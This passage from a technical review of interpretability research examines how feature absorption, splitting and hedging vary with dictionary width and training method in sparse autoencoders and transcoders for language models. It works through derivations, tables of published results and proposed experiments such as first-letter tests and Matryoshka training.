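Karvonen and colleagues tested a larger range. They trained seven types of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Averaged over dictionaries with an L0 between 40 and 200, absorption got worse with width in all seven types, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. They then scored Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Absorption again got worse with width, while reconstruction and the automated interpretability score improved.

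A latent for one word is easy to describe, so the latents in a wider dictionary can be more interpretable on average even though its letter latents miss more words.

Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE in their own suite on the same number of tokens, so each latent in the wider SAEs activated fewer times on average during training. At an L0 of 40, 500 million tokens give each latent an average of about 4.9 million activations in the smallest dictionaries, but only about 305,000 in the largest. This difference could explain some of the increase in absorption. The trend in Gemma Scope makes it less likely to be the whole explanation, since Google DeepMind trained those SAEs separately.

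Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting causes the decline. They saw a similar decline in spurious correlation removal, a test that deletes a fixed number of latents. That number is a smaller share of a larger dictionary, so they repeated the test, deleting between 5 and 500 latents. For most types of SAE, wider dictionaries still did worse. This is consistent with a concept being spread over more latents in a wider SAE, but it doesn't distinguish splitting from absorption.

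### Old latents divided or new ones added

A larger dictionary can use its extra latents to divide a concept the smaller one already represents, as when one latent for L becomes two, or to represent something the smaller one left out. Both make the list of latents longer and more specific, so counting latents doesn't distinguish them.

Leask, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this, called SAE stitching, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They insert a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. The error should fall if the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacks, and rise if the smaller SAE already represents that information, because the two contributions then overshoot. In the second case, the latent can instead replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

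The reason is visible in the arithmetic. Let $e$ be the smaller SAE's error on some token and $w$ the vector that the inserted latent adds, meaning its activation times its decoder direction. The squared error changes by

$$\lVert e - w \rVert^2 - \lVert e \rVert^2 = \lVert w \rVert^2 - 2\,w \cdot e$$

The change is negative only if more than half of what the latent writes was missing.

Leask and colleagues found both kinds of latent. The new ones show that the smaller SAE was incomplete, and the replacements show that some of the additional latents in a wider SAE re-encode information the smaller one already captured.

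An absorbing latent falls between the two. Suppose that in the four-feature experiment, the smaller SAE has a latent for the parent $f_0$ but none for the child $f_1$. On an input $f_0 + f_1$, it outputs $f_0$, leaving an error of $f_1$. The absorbing latent from the larger SAE writes $f_0 + f_1$. Inserting it adds the missing child but also adds the parent a second time, so the squared error stays at 1 even though the latent carries new information. The error falls to zero only when the larger SAE's parent and child latents together replace the old parent latent, so a stitching test should try groups of latents as well as single ones.

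The other tool, the meta-SAE, is a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of the first. It rewrites each direction as a sparse sum of more basic directions. Chanin and colleagues cite an example from *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce, Leask and colleagues, 2024), in which a latent for "Einstein" breaks down into "German", "Physicist" and "starts with E". Absorption would produce a component like the last one, but this doesn't prove absorption, because a latent for a name might contain its first letter even if the E latent also fires. Still, the meta-SAE gives researchers a list of latents to check without needing labels for every concept.

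Leask and colleagues also found that latents in a large SAE often break down into components that resemble latents in a smaller one. A latent that seems new in the larger SAE may therefore be a frequent combination of concepts that the smaller one already had.

Stitching would work on transcoders with little change, since the formula needs only the error on the MLP output and the vector each latent writes. A meta-SAE on a transcoder's decoder would show what each latent writes but not what makes it fire, which would require a separate analysis of the encoder directions.

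### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Narrowing a dictionary makes a different fault worse, even if it reduces absorption. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how an SAE with fewer latents than there are features mixes parts of several features into one latent when those features tend to occur together. Reconstruction error causes this mixing, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity.

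The parent and child from the toy experiment show how this works. The parent is present with probability 0.25, and in a fifth of those cases, so with probability 0.05, the child is present too. Suppose the SAE can spare only one latent for the pair, and that it fires at strength 1 whenever the parent is present. It could write the parent alone, $f_0$, or it could write $f_0 + c f_1$, with some amount $c$ of the child mixed in. The expected squared error is

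$$0.05\,(1-c)^2 + 0.20\,c^2$$

The error is 0.05 at $c = 0$ and falls to its minimum of 0.04 at $c = 0.2$. The SAE therefore does better by always writing a fifth of the child, even though this is too little when the child is present and wrong when it is absent. With a second latent, the SAE could represent the child separately and wouldn't need to hedge, but the sparsity pressure would then favour absorption.

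In hedging, the general latent picks up some of the specific feature, while in absorption, the specific latent picks up the general feature and the general latent develops gaps. The first-letter test detects only absorption. A narrow dictionary's S latent might fire on nearly every S word and score very well on this test, even though it writes a mixture of S and whatever is common among S words. Absorption could therefore rise with width while hedging falls, and a researcher who measured only absorption would conclude that every increase in width made the dictionary worse.

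*Feature Hedging* finds that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Their training requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input without the rest, which keeps general latents intact but also makes that part a narrow dictionary.

Training on input-output pairs probably doesn't prevent this kind of mixing. In an appendix, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained small MLPs to imitate the layer-17 MLP of Gemma 3 4B. Like transcoders, these students learn from input-output pairs, but nothing forces them to be sparse. A student as wide as the original, with 10,240 neurons, closely matched 72.6% of the original's neurons. Repeatedly halving the student's width reduced this share to 28.2%, then 6.3%, then 0.9%.

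The narrow students still imitated the layer fairly well, and one case suggests how. Neuron 4300 in the original layer fires on an opening bracket before an aside. No neuron in the 2,560-neuron student matches it, but one that fires on dashes also writes some of neuron 4300's direction. On 87 of the 100 tokens where this dash neuron fires most strongly, neuron 4300 is among the 32 most active neurons in the original layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe this as superposition, meaning that several features share the same units. It also looks much like hedging, because a network with too few units has used one unit to approximate two things that occur together.

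### A width sweep on transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders with $k = 64$ on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, at five widths from about 32,000 to a million latents. They asked which latents resemble individual neurons in the MLP and which reappear when training starts from a different random seed:

| Width | 32k | 65k | 128k | 256k | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons whose output direction some latent matches (%) | 78.3 | 86.7 | 89.9 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
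| Latents that match a neuron on both input and output | 8.1k | 10.2k | 11.8k | 14.2k | 11.5k |
| Latents that recur with a second seed | 9.8k | 13.0k | 16.5k | 20.4k | 22.0k |
| Share of all activations from recurring latents (%) | 29.6 | 24.9 | 21.6 | 20.4 | 13.7 |

A match requires a cosine similarity of about 0.7, which is too high to occur by chance. Even the best of a million random directions in the model's 2,560 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with a given neuron.

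The first row levels off near 93%. By 256,000 latents, the transcoder has a decoder direction for nearly every neuron, and quadrupling the width from there adds no more. In the third row, the number of recurring latents only a little more than doubles as the dictionary grows 32 times wider, so their share of the dictionary falls from about 30% to 2%.

Most of the additional latents are particular to one training run, so neither "old latents divided" nor "new ones added" quite describes them. If they were stable new concepts, or natural divisions of old latents such as uppercase and lowercase L, many more of them should recur across runs. They could be arbitrary divisions of broader concepts or directions that training never properly settled, and there is some evidence for the second possibility. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, those that didn't match a neuron had a median cosine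 similarity of 0.48 with their own random starting directions, while those that did match a neuron had turned almost completely away from theirs.

The second row has the clearest sign of splitting. At $k = 64$, the number of latents that match a neuron on both sides rises to 14.2k and then falls to 11.5k, while the share of neurons with a matching output direction hardly changes. That would happen if some latents became more selective about when to fire but kept writing roughly what the neuron writes. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest something similar, that competition between latents probably forces "more specialization and weaker alignment" in sparser transcoders. At $k = 128$, the number of latents that match on both sides levels off.

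The number of recurring latents depends heavily on the training method. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders with JumpReLU, an activation function that sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. With 262,000 latents, the JumpReLU transcoder had 67,000 that recurred, compared with 21,000 in the TopK transcoder of the same width. Only about 13,000 of the JumpReLU latents matched a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what the rest of the recurring ones are. The slow growth in the table was measured with one TopK recipe at one layer, so it may not hold for transcoders in general.

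Nominal width can also be misleading, because some latents never fire. In the main TopK sweep, about 895,000 of the million latents fired at least once on a sample of some 200,000 tokens. In a second set of TopK transcoders, trained with different code, the number of active latents rose only from 83,000 to 111,000 as nominal width grew from 262,000 to a million. A curve of absorption against nominal width would look nearly flat for those transcoders because the number of active latents grew so little.

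For comparison, an appendix reports results from two MLP-output SAEs that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained at the same layer, with 262,144 latents and $k = 64$. About 4.8% of their latents (roughly 12,600) recurred between seeds, so the transcoder had about 60% more recurring latents. This suggests that a transcoder's latents may be somewhat more stable at this layer. It doesn't show that they split less, and two seeds of each are too few to estimate how much the gap would vary.

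### Latents per neuron

A direct way to look for splitting is to count how many latents match the same neuron. In a public Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for the same layer, with about 262,000 latents, the median matched neuron has two latents and the average is 2.5.

The count of two latents per neuron mostly reflects the neuron's two signs rather than splitting. Neurons in this type of MLP can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Different inputs produce the two cases, which push the output in opposite directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat them as separate units. A transcoder latent can't go negative, so representing both sides of one neuron takes two latents.

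Some real splits do occur. Certain neurons track the model's position in a line of text, which helps it predict line breaks. At layer 21, two latents match the same side of one such neuron, and each peaks at a slightly different position in the line. They resemble the two L latents, except that position varies continuously and has no natural boundary like the one between capitals and lowercase. Shabalin and Piotrowski think it may be better to describe such latents as points along a curve than as pieces of one feature.

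A transcoder can also split a neuron by meaning. Neuron 5039 at layer 22 fires on "red" and on "transparent", among other things. One transcoder has separate latents for these uses, including one that fires only on "red" and one for transparency in the sense of openness and fairness. This kind of splitting is useful because the neuron combined unrelated concepts. The transcoder also duplicates one of the meanings, with a second "red" latent that fires alongside the first. Both "red" latents write something close to a weighted sum of four neurons, with cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.78, which is the kind of breakdown a meta-SAE is designed to find.

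Latents also fire less often than the neurons they match, with a median latent-to-neuron frequency ratio of 0.34. A neuron counts as firing when it is among the 32 most active on a token. Absorption would produce such a ratio if more specific latents fired in place of the matched latent on some tokens. But a latent would also fire less often if it responded to only one of the neuron's meanings, or if it stayed inactive when the neuron's activation was weaker.

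Another of their results seems at first to favour that last explanation. They used each neuron's activation to predict when its latent fires, and found a median AUC of at least 0.977. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen token on which the latent fires has a higher neuron activation than a randomly chosen token on which it doesn't.) The latent therefore appears to fire reliably whenever the neuron is active enough.

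However, absorption barely lowers AUC, because a latent is silent on most tokens. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on 300 of 100,000 tokens, and its latent fires on 100 of those 300 and on no other tokens. Even if the neuron were more active on all 200 missed tokens than on any token where the latent fires, the AUC would still be $1 - 200/99{,}900$, or about 0.998. It would be more informative to report the share of strongly active tokens on which the latent is silent, and which latents fire on those tokens instead.

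### What their absorption score measures

Shabalin and Piotrowski come closest to this in Appendix R, where they ask whether transcoder latents divide neurons into clusters. They name three conditions for a clean division: each latent fires only when its parent neuron is active (absorption), the latents belonging to a neuron together account for all its activations (coverage), and only one of those latents fires at a time (exclusivity).

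They measure the first with two scores. For every latent that fires at least 10 times on a sample of 10 million tokens, they find the MLP neurons whose weights are closest to its own. $p_1$ is how often the closest neuron is among the 128 most active when the latent fires, and $p_{2:4}$ is how often at least one of the next three closest neurons is.

| Transcoder, layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B | $p_1$ | $p_{2:4}$ |
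|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 32$ | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| The same, with encoders that start at neuron directions | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| The same start, plus a loss that pulls each latent towards a few neurons | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Up to 16 latents assigned to each neuron | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Gemma Scope 2, lower L0 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

$p_1$ would be about 0.01 by chance, so latents clearly tend to fire when a particular neuron is active. The value of 1.00 follows from the design, which lets a latent fire only when its assigned neuron is active.

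A high $p_1$ shows that latents are nested inside neurons. This nesting makes absorption possible because the specific unit is active only when the general one is, but a high $p_1$ doesn't show that any general latent has stopped firing. Coverage is closer to the recall that the first-letter test measures, but the paper reports no score for it. It says only that coverage is hard to achieve in practice, partly because latents tend not to fire on every example in their cluster.

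They write in their discussion of related work that splitting and absorption in the usual sense "do not appear in our transcoders by default". The count of latents per neuron gives some support to the claim about splitting, at least at layer 22 and when neurons are what is being split. The evidence on absorption is much weaker, because they didn't run a first-letter test and neither $p_1$ nor the AUC can reveal gaps in a general latent. They add that their changes to training can cause both.

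We would learn little about splitting from reconstruction error, because a transcoder could divide its concepts quite differently and still reconstruct almost as well. The design with up to 16 latents per neuron forces latents to divide neurons, yet it leaves 22.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 19.5% for the ordinary transcoder with the same $k$.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Anthropic's work on tracing circuits uses cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) describes splitting and absorption as limitations of the method, and as two ways latents can end up at the wrong level of abstraction for the question someone is asking. It discusses both qualitatively and doesn't estimate how common either is.

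They respond by grouping related latents by hand into "supernodes", which act as single units in a diagram of the model's computation. They acknowledge that this is laborious and depends on the researcher's judgement.

Grouping works well for splitting. If one latent handles uppercase L and another lowercase, a researcher can recognise both from their examples and merge them with little loss. Grouping helps much less with absorption. A diagram for a prompt about the spelling of "short" includes only latents that fire on that prompt. If the S latent doesn't fire, it will be missing from the diagram, and the latent that carries the letter information will appear to be about the word "short". To group that latent correctly, the researcher would have to notice that it also writes the S direction, which its strongest examples wouldn't show. Groups made for one prompt also may not work for another,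 because latents for different words may have absorbed the letter there.

Measuring absorption in these transcoders would require a separate calculation for each layer a latent writes to. A word latent might supply the letter at one layer while the general letter latent supplies it at the others. Many latents write mostly to later layers, so a test limited to the layer where a latent reads could miss most of what it writes. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two public cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Latents unlike any single neuron generally had more than 80% of their squared decoder weight in later layers. For latents that resembled a neuron, the figure in late layers was closer to half.

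### The missing measurement

Paulo and colleagues trained transcoders at three widths but published no absorption scores by width, so their results can't show whether transcoders follow the same trend as SAEs. Shabalin and Piotrowski also studied multiple widths but did not run the first-letter test. Neither study reports an F1-jump count for transcoders.

Much of what such a measurement needs already exists, including the TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski have released. Training another transcoder on a single layer took them about three hours on one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre graphics card. If MLP-output SAEs take as long to train, training both types at five widths with two seeds each would produce 20 dictionaries in about 60 hours of computing. The researcher would then report the number of main latents per letter, their recall, the absorption score and the number of active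 latents at each width.

However, layer 22 may be a poor place to start because it is well into a 34-layer model, and its MLP output may contain little information about first letters, which would leave few tokens to test. Latents that match neurons are also much less common in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, so the correspondence at layer 22 can't be assumed to hold there. A sweep at an early layer would be more likely to find letter latents, and a probe on the MLP output could first check whether it contains first-letter information.

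## How training on input-output pairs changes the incentive to absorb

No experiment has settled whether transcoders absorb more or less than matched SAEs, but their loss functions give some idea of what to expect. Training on input-output pairs should preserve the incentive to absorb wherever the MLP writes both the general and the specific concept, and remove it where the MLP writes only one of them. Nobody has tested the derivation below or its predictions on trained dictionaries.

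### What a merged latent saves

Take a parent direction $f_0$ and a child direction $f_1$, perpendicular and of length one, as in the four-feature experiment. On a token such as "short", the SAE has to reproduce $f_0 + f_1$. It can fire one latent for each direction, or a single merged latent that writes both. If every decoder direction has length one, the merged latent writes $(f_0 + f_1)/\sqrt{2}$ and has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$ to produce the same output:

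| On a child token | Active latents (L0) | Total activation (L1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Merged latent | 1 | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ | 0 |

When a token has only the parent feature, both solutions activate one latent at strength 1, so the entire reduction in L1 penalty comes from child tokens. These make up 5% of the inputs in the four-feature experiment, where merging would lower the average L1 penalty from 0.30 to about 0.27.

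An L1 penalty rewards every step towards merging. Suppose the child latent writes a fraction $\delta$ of the parent and the parent latent supplies the rest. The total activation on a child token is then

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

which falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. TopK rewards only the last step, because it limits the number of active latents and ignores how strongly they fire. At $\delta = 0.5$, both latents are still active and the dictionary has saved nothing.

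When the parent latent stops firing on a token, a TopK dictionary can activate another latent in its place. If another feature is present at strength $m$ and has no active latent yet, reconstructing it lowers the squared error by $m^2$. If every feature present already has an active latent, the extra one doesn't reduce the error. In the BatchTopK experiment that Chanin and colleagues ran with twelve features, an input contains 2.14 features on average and $k$ is 2. Merging the parent and child lowers the average to 1.90, which is below $k$. Real dictionaries probably also have too few active latents to represent every feature present, since their reconstruction usually improves as $k$ rises.

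### The same saving at an MLP output

For a transcoder, let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the parent and child directions in the MLP input, and $v_0$ and $v_1$ the directions that the MLP writes for them. Both pairs are orthonormal. On a child token, suppose the MLP writes $y = v_0 + v_1$. The transcoder can produce this with two latents, each at strength 1, or with one latent that writes $(v_0 + v_1)/\sqrt{2}$ at strength $\sqrt{2}$. L0, L1 and the squared error are the same as in the table, because they don't depend on where the input came from.

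However, a transcoder can make this saving only if two further conditions hold. The MLP must write both directions on the child token. A residual-stream SAE meets the equivalent condition whenever both features are present, since it has to reproduce the vector that contains them. An MLP may write a good deal of one and little of the other. If it writes $\alpha$ of the parent and 1 of the child, merging saves

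$$1 + \alpha - \sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}$$

in L1, or 0.59 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.38 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.10 at $\alpha = 0.1$. Under TopK, merging always frees one place, but at $\alpha = 0.1$ the dictionary could free the same place by leaving out the parent altogether, for an error of only 0.01.

The MLP input must also let the encoder turn the parent latent off on child tokens. The encoder can do this easily if the input has a direction for the child, because $u_0 - u_1$ then works just as $f_0 - f_1$ does in an SAE. Single words meet this condition because the MLP input encodes the current token's identity.

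Absorption is harder if the MLP computes the child feature from two inputs. Suppose the parent is "a person's name", and the MLP writes the child direction only for Michael Jordan. Its input has one direction for the first name Michael and another for the surname Jordan, but none for the pair. To turn off the parent latent for Michael Jordan, the encoder has to subtract at least half of each direction. The latent then fires at half strength for every other Michael and every other Jordan, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 each time unless other latents correct it.

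An MLP-output SAE doesn't have this problem, because its input already contains $v_1$. It can use the encoder $v_0 - v_1$, where subtracting $v_1$ affects only Michael Jordan. Transcoders should therefore absorb less than MLP-output SAEs when the MLP itself computes the specific concept. The first-letter test can't detect this advantage, because its specific concepts are single tokens. TopK also makes the prediction less certain, since stronger latents can keep the parent latent out of the top $k$ even if its encoder subtracts nothing.

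### Three cases for one word

Return to "short", with "starts with S" as the parent. What a transcoder gains from absorption depends on what the MLP writes on that token and on whether a skip connection supplies some of it:

| Case | Left for the latents to write | Separate latents (L0, L1) | Merged latent (L0, L1) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP writes both, no skip connection | $v_0 + v_1$ | 2, 2 | 1, 1.41 | absorption, much as in an MLP-output SAE |
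| MLP writes only the child | $v_1$ | 1, 1 | no saving | the letter latent is off, correctly |
| MLP writes both, skip connection supplies half the parent | $0.5\,v_0 + v_1$ | 2, 1.5 | 1, 1.12 | absorption, with a smaller saving in L1 |
| MLP writes both, skip connection supplies all of the parent | $v_1$ | 1, 1 | no saving | no letter latent to absorb |

In the first case, the transcoder should absorb about as much as an MLP-output SAE with the same width and $k$. Paulo and colleagues' expectation of equal absorption has the best support here. The transcoder may still absorb less than a residual-stream SAE, which has to fit far more into its $k$ latents and so may gain more from merging features.

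In the second case, the letter latent is correct not to fire. If the MLP writes the letter on other S words, the latent's encoder would still be $u_0 - u_1$, as in absorption, but because that accurately reflects what the MLP does.

Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption might be detectable from the mismatch it creates between a latent's encoder and decoder, though they warn that such mismatches can have other causes. In a transcoder, the second case is one of those causes. The "short" latent can distinguish this case from absorption, because its decoder should contain none of $v_0$ if the letter latent is rightly off. A residual-stream SAE would still have to represent the letter on "short", so in this case the transcoder has less incentive to absorb than a residual-stream SAE, but no less incentive than an MLP-output SAE.

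In the third case, how much a skip transcoder gains from absorption depends on how much of the letter its linear map can carry. The loss doesn't penalise this map for being dense, so the latents have less to produce when the map can write part of the output. Paulo and colleagues believe that the skip connection spares the latents from redundantly translating the linear part of the MLP. The map seems more likely to carry general concepts than specific ones. In Gemma 2 2B, it has 2,304 input dimensions, many fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so it can't give each token a separate, exact output. But thousands of tokens share a letter, and writing it correctly reduces the error on all of them.

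The linear map can also create exceptions. Suppose the MLP writes the letter at strength 1 on half the S words and leaves it out on the rest. If the map can't distinguish the two groups, it minimises its error by writing the letter at strength 0.5 on both. The latents then have to add half the letter on the first group and subtract half on the second. A latent for a word in the second group would write $v_1 - 0.5\,v_0$, and the projection metric would miss this because it counts only positive contributions. Tests of skip transcoders should therefore check negative contributions too.

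### Whether matching a function rules absorption out

Korznikov and colleagues are more hopeful about transcoders. They argue that an SAE can reach a low error with latents that are "geometrically convenient but mechanistically unfaithful". They think a transcoder can't use such latents because it has to reproduce what the MLP does across the whole range of inputs. Absorption looks like a convenient but unfaithful code, so if they are right, transcoders should have less of it.

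The argument doesn't work for the simple case derived above. A transcoder that merges parent and child gives the right output for $u_0$ and for $u_0 + u_1$, the only combinations in the data. On $u_1$ alone, it would write $v_0 + v_1$ even if the MLP would write only $v_1$, but training never includes that input because every "short" token starts with S. Matching the MLP on real text therefore can't rule out the merged solution.

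Researchers could create the missing input by adding the "short" direction to the MLP's input for a word that doesn't begin with S. They could then check whether the MLP and the transcoder each write the letter S. If only the transcoder does, the merged latent is unfaithful. If both do, the MLP may have a unit that handles "short" and its first letter together, in which case the transcoder has copied the MLP correctly.

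The second result is possible because many transcoder latents resemble individual neurons, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found. A latent could fail to fire on "short" because the neuron it copies also fails to fire there. The first-letter test would count this as absorption, even though the transcoder's training would not be to blame, and the effect is the same for someone who wants a reliable S detector.

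A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. If an MLP has separate neurons for the parent and the child, a transcoder can copy both exactly, since its encoder receives the same input as the neurons. An SAE has to infer which neurons were active from the sum of their outputs. Training may therefore reach the faithful solution more easily with a transcoder, even if absorption would lower its loss slightly further.

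### What the Sparse Transformer comparison measured

The best evidence for the hopeful view comes from the Sparse Transformer, the small language model in which Korznikov and colleagues let only 8 of 8,192 MLP neurons fire on each token. Its neurons are easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same language-modelling loss. When GPT-4o-mini described neurons and used its descriptions to predict where they fire, its accuracy was 0.866 for the Sparse Transformer and 0.605 for the ordinary model.

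In the main run, on the third of the five layers, the transcoder's average match with the true output directions was 0.709 and the SAE's 0.465, with normalised squared errors of 0.01 and 0.038. The researchers repeated the comparison with three seeds in each of five settings:

| Setting | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE | Output match, transcoder | Output match, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 4$ | 0.0237 | 0.0681 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
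| TopK, $k = 8$ | 0.0094 | 0.0358 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, $k = 16$ | 0.0068 | 0.0247 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, $k = 8$ | 0.0099 | 0.0451 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, $k = 8$ | 0.0361 | 0.0528 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder is well ahead in every row, and the differences between seeds are tiny by comparison.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the transcoder's lead to its objective, but the encoder may explain much of it. A transcoder latent computes the same kind of function as a neuron, a linear function of the MLP input followed by a threshold. The SAE's encoder receives only the sum of eight overlapping directions in 256 dimensions. If those directions were random and equally strong, an inactive latent would typically pick up about 0.18 of interference, and the largest value among 8,000 such latents would be about 0.7. The SAE could therefore easily select a neuron that hadn't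 fired over one that had fired at half strength.

The transcoder also leads at other values of $k$ and under other sparsity schemes, but this doesn't test the explanation from interference, because those changes affect which latents stay active while leaving the encoder linear in the MLP input. An SAE with a more powerful encoder might help to separate the two explanations, though such encoders have their own risks.

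#### Why the average says little about absorption

In full absorption, the parent latent writes exactly the right direction, as it did in the four-feature experiment, and fails only in when it fires. The match between output directions would be a perfect 1 for that latent. Only the child latent would show a weaker match, at about 0.71. (The transcoder's average of 0.709 is no sign of this. It changes with $k$, and a perfect 0.71 for every neuron would be an odd coincidence.)

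Very different sets of latents can also produce the same average. The best of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.24 with a given neuron. A transcoder could therefore average 0.709 by recovering about 60% of the neurons perfectly and the rest no better than chance, and the SAE could average 0.465 by recovering about 30% perfectly. Both scores are possible without either dictionary merging anything. The measure also lets several neurons share the same closest latent.

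The average match on the input side is lower, at 0.564 for the transcoder with $k = 8$. A parent latent with the encoder $u_0 - u_1$ would lower this average, since its cosine similarity with $u_0$ is 0.71, but so would many other errors.

A transcoder that perfectly recovered the Sparse Transformer's neurons could still show absorption. Those neurons were trained under a limit of eight active per token, so the language model may have merged general and specific concepts, which would use fewer of the eight. The transcoder would then reproduce the merged neurons.

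Korznikov and colleagues also use the word "absorbed" for a different result, in which they trained a smaller student MLP to imitate the sparse layer. The student had 1,024 neurons and no sparsity limit. On average, 80% of a sparse neuron's weight fell on about 20 student neurons, and each student neuron drew 80% of its weight from about 150 sparse neurons. Sparse neurons that often fired together shared more of the same student neurons. This is closer to feature hedging than to absorption, since the student has too few neurons and no penalty on how many it uses.

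#### What a re-analysis would look for

Korznikov and colleagues released all 35 language models they trained, with checkpoints along the way. If researchers have to train the dictionaries again, a layer this small makes that fairly cheap. They could then measure absorption directly:

1. Find pairs of true neurons in which one almost never fires without the other, while the other often fires alone. These are the child and the parent.
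2. Match each neuron to a latent, using both input and output directions for the transcoder.
3. Compare how often the parent's latent fires when the parent neuron is active alone with how often it fires when the child is active too.
4. Where it fires less often with the child, check whether the child's latent supplies the parent's direction.

The runs with $k = 4$ would be the most useful because a dictionary must then represent eight active neurons with four latents, so merging can reduce its error. At $k = 8$, it can use one latent per active neuron, so a perfect copy has no error and gains nothing from merging. The match between output directions is lower at $k = 4$, falling from 0.709 to 0.661 for transcoders and from 0.464 to 0.378 for SAEs. Merging would lower the match, but a dictionary that dropped some neurons could score the same.

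There may not be enough nested pairs to test, where one neuron fires only when the other does. The paper reports pairs of neurons that fire together far more often than chance, but that is a weaker relation than nesting.

### Nested training

The derivation suggests that changing the sparsity incentive would affect absorption more directly than changing the target. Matryoshka training does this, and either kind of dictionary can use it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the dictionary into nested parts, each of which has to reconstruct the input without help from later latents. Leaving out a term that revives dead latents, the loss is

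$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert a - \hat a_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat a_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes.

Suppose the first part contains the parent latent but not the child latent. On a child token, the target is $f_0 + f_1$. The first part's squared error is 2 if the parent latent is off and 1 if it fires. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss on every child token for each nested part that contains the parent without the child. Once the parent latent fires reliably, a child latent that also wrote $f_0$ would overshoot the target, so the loss is lowest when the child latent writes only $f_1$.

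This protection works only when a boundary between parts separates the two latents. If both first appear in the same part, the loss does not discourage absorption between them. Bussmann and colleagues tried both fixed boundaries and boundaries drawn at random for each batch. The random boundaries would separate most pairs in at least some batches.

The same argument applies to a transcoder, with the MLP output $y$ replacing $a$ as the target. If the MLP writes both directions, a parent latent that doesn't fire again adds 1 to the first part's error. If the MLP writes only the child direction, a parent latent that doesn't fire adds no error, so nested training wouldn't push the letter latent to fire where it shouldn't. If a skip connection supplies a share $\gamma$ of the parent direction to every part, the penalty shrinks from 1 to $(1-\gamma)^2$.

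#### Results for SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues first tested nested training on a tree of artificial features in 20 dimensions. An ordinary SAE learned parent latents that turned off when a child feature was present. The Matryoshka SAE's parent latents stayed on, and its decoder directions matched the true features with little overlap.

They also give an example unrelated to spelling, from a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" because a new latent for that name fired instead, which is the same fault as in the first-letter test.

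On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs reportedly have much lower absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. The larger SAEBench comparison shows similar results, though Matryoshka SAEs still have some absorption and tend to hedge more.

#### Results for transcoders

Paulo and colleagues suggested that Matryoshka (nested) training might reduce absorption in both SAEs and skip transcoders, but they didn't try it. In the Sparse Transformer experiments, nested training lowered transcoders' match with the true output directions from 0.709 to 0.559 and nearly quadrupled their error. The match fell by roughly 21% in both transcoders and SAEs, so the harm doesn't seem to be specific to transcoders.

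The experiment didn't measure absorption, so those figures don't show that nested training failed to reduce it. At $k = 8$ there was little reason to absorb, and the true neurons may not form a hierarchy that nested parts could follow. In those conditions, nested training would have the drawback of hedging and few of the benefits. The Matryoshka transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested on two-word phrases did better than a plain one, but that result isn't an absorption score either.

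Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 would be a good place to run the first-letter test next, because it includes public transcoders for Gemma 3. Before comparing its dictionaries with others, researchers should check whether those dictionaries were trained with a nested loss. A nested transcoder could easily show less absorption than an ordinary SAE even if training on input-output pairs had no effect. The cleanest experiment would be to train an SAE and a transcoder, each with and without the nested loss, on the same MLP at the same $k$.

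### Synthetic data with input-output pairs

Synthetic data could test the three cases, since the experimenter chooses the imaginary MLP's output. The four-feature experiment is too small to support many conclusions about dictionaries with thousands of latents. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) offers a much larger version, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees in which each parent has four children. A child can appear only when its parent does, and no two children of the same parent appear together.

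The generator first decides which features are present, then draws a strength for each one. It applies the rules of the hierarchy to this list of strengths, $c$, and adds up the corresponding directions:

$$a = D^\top c + b$$

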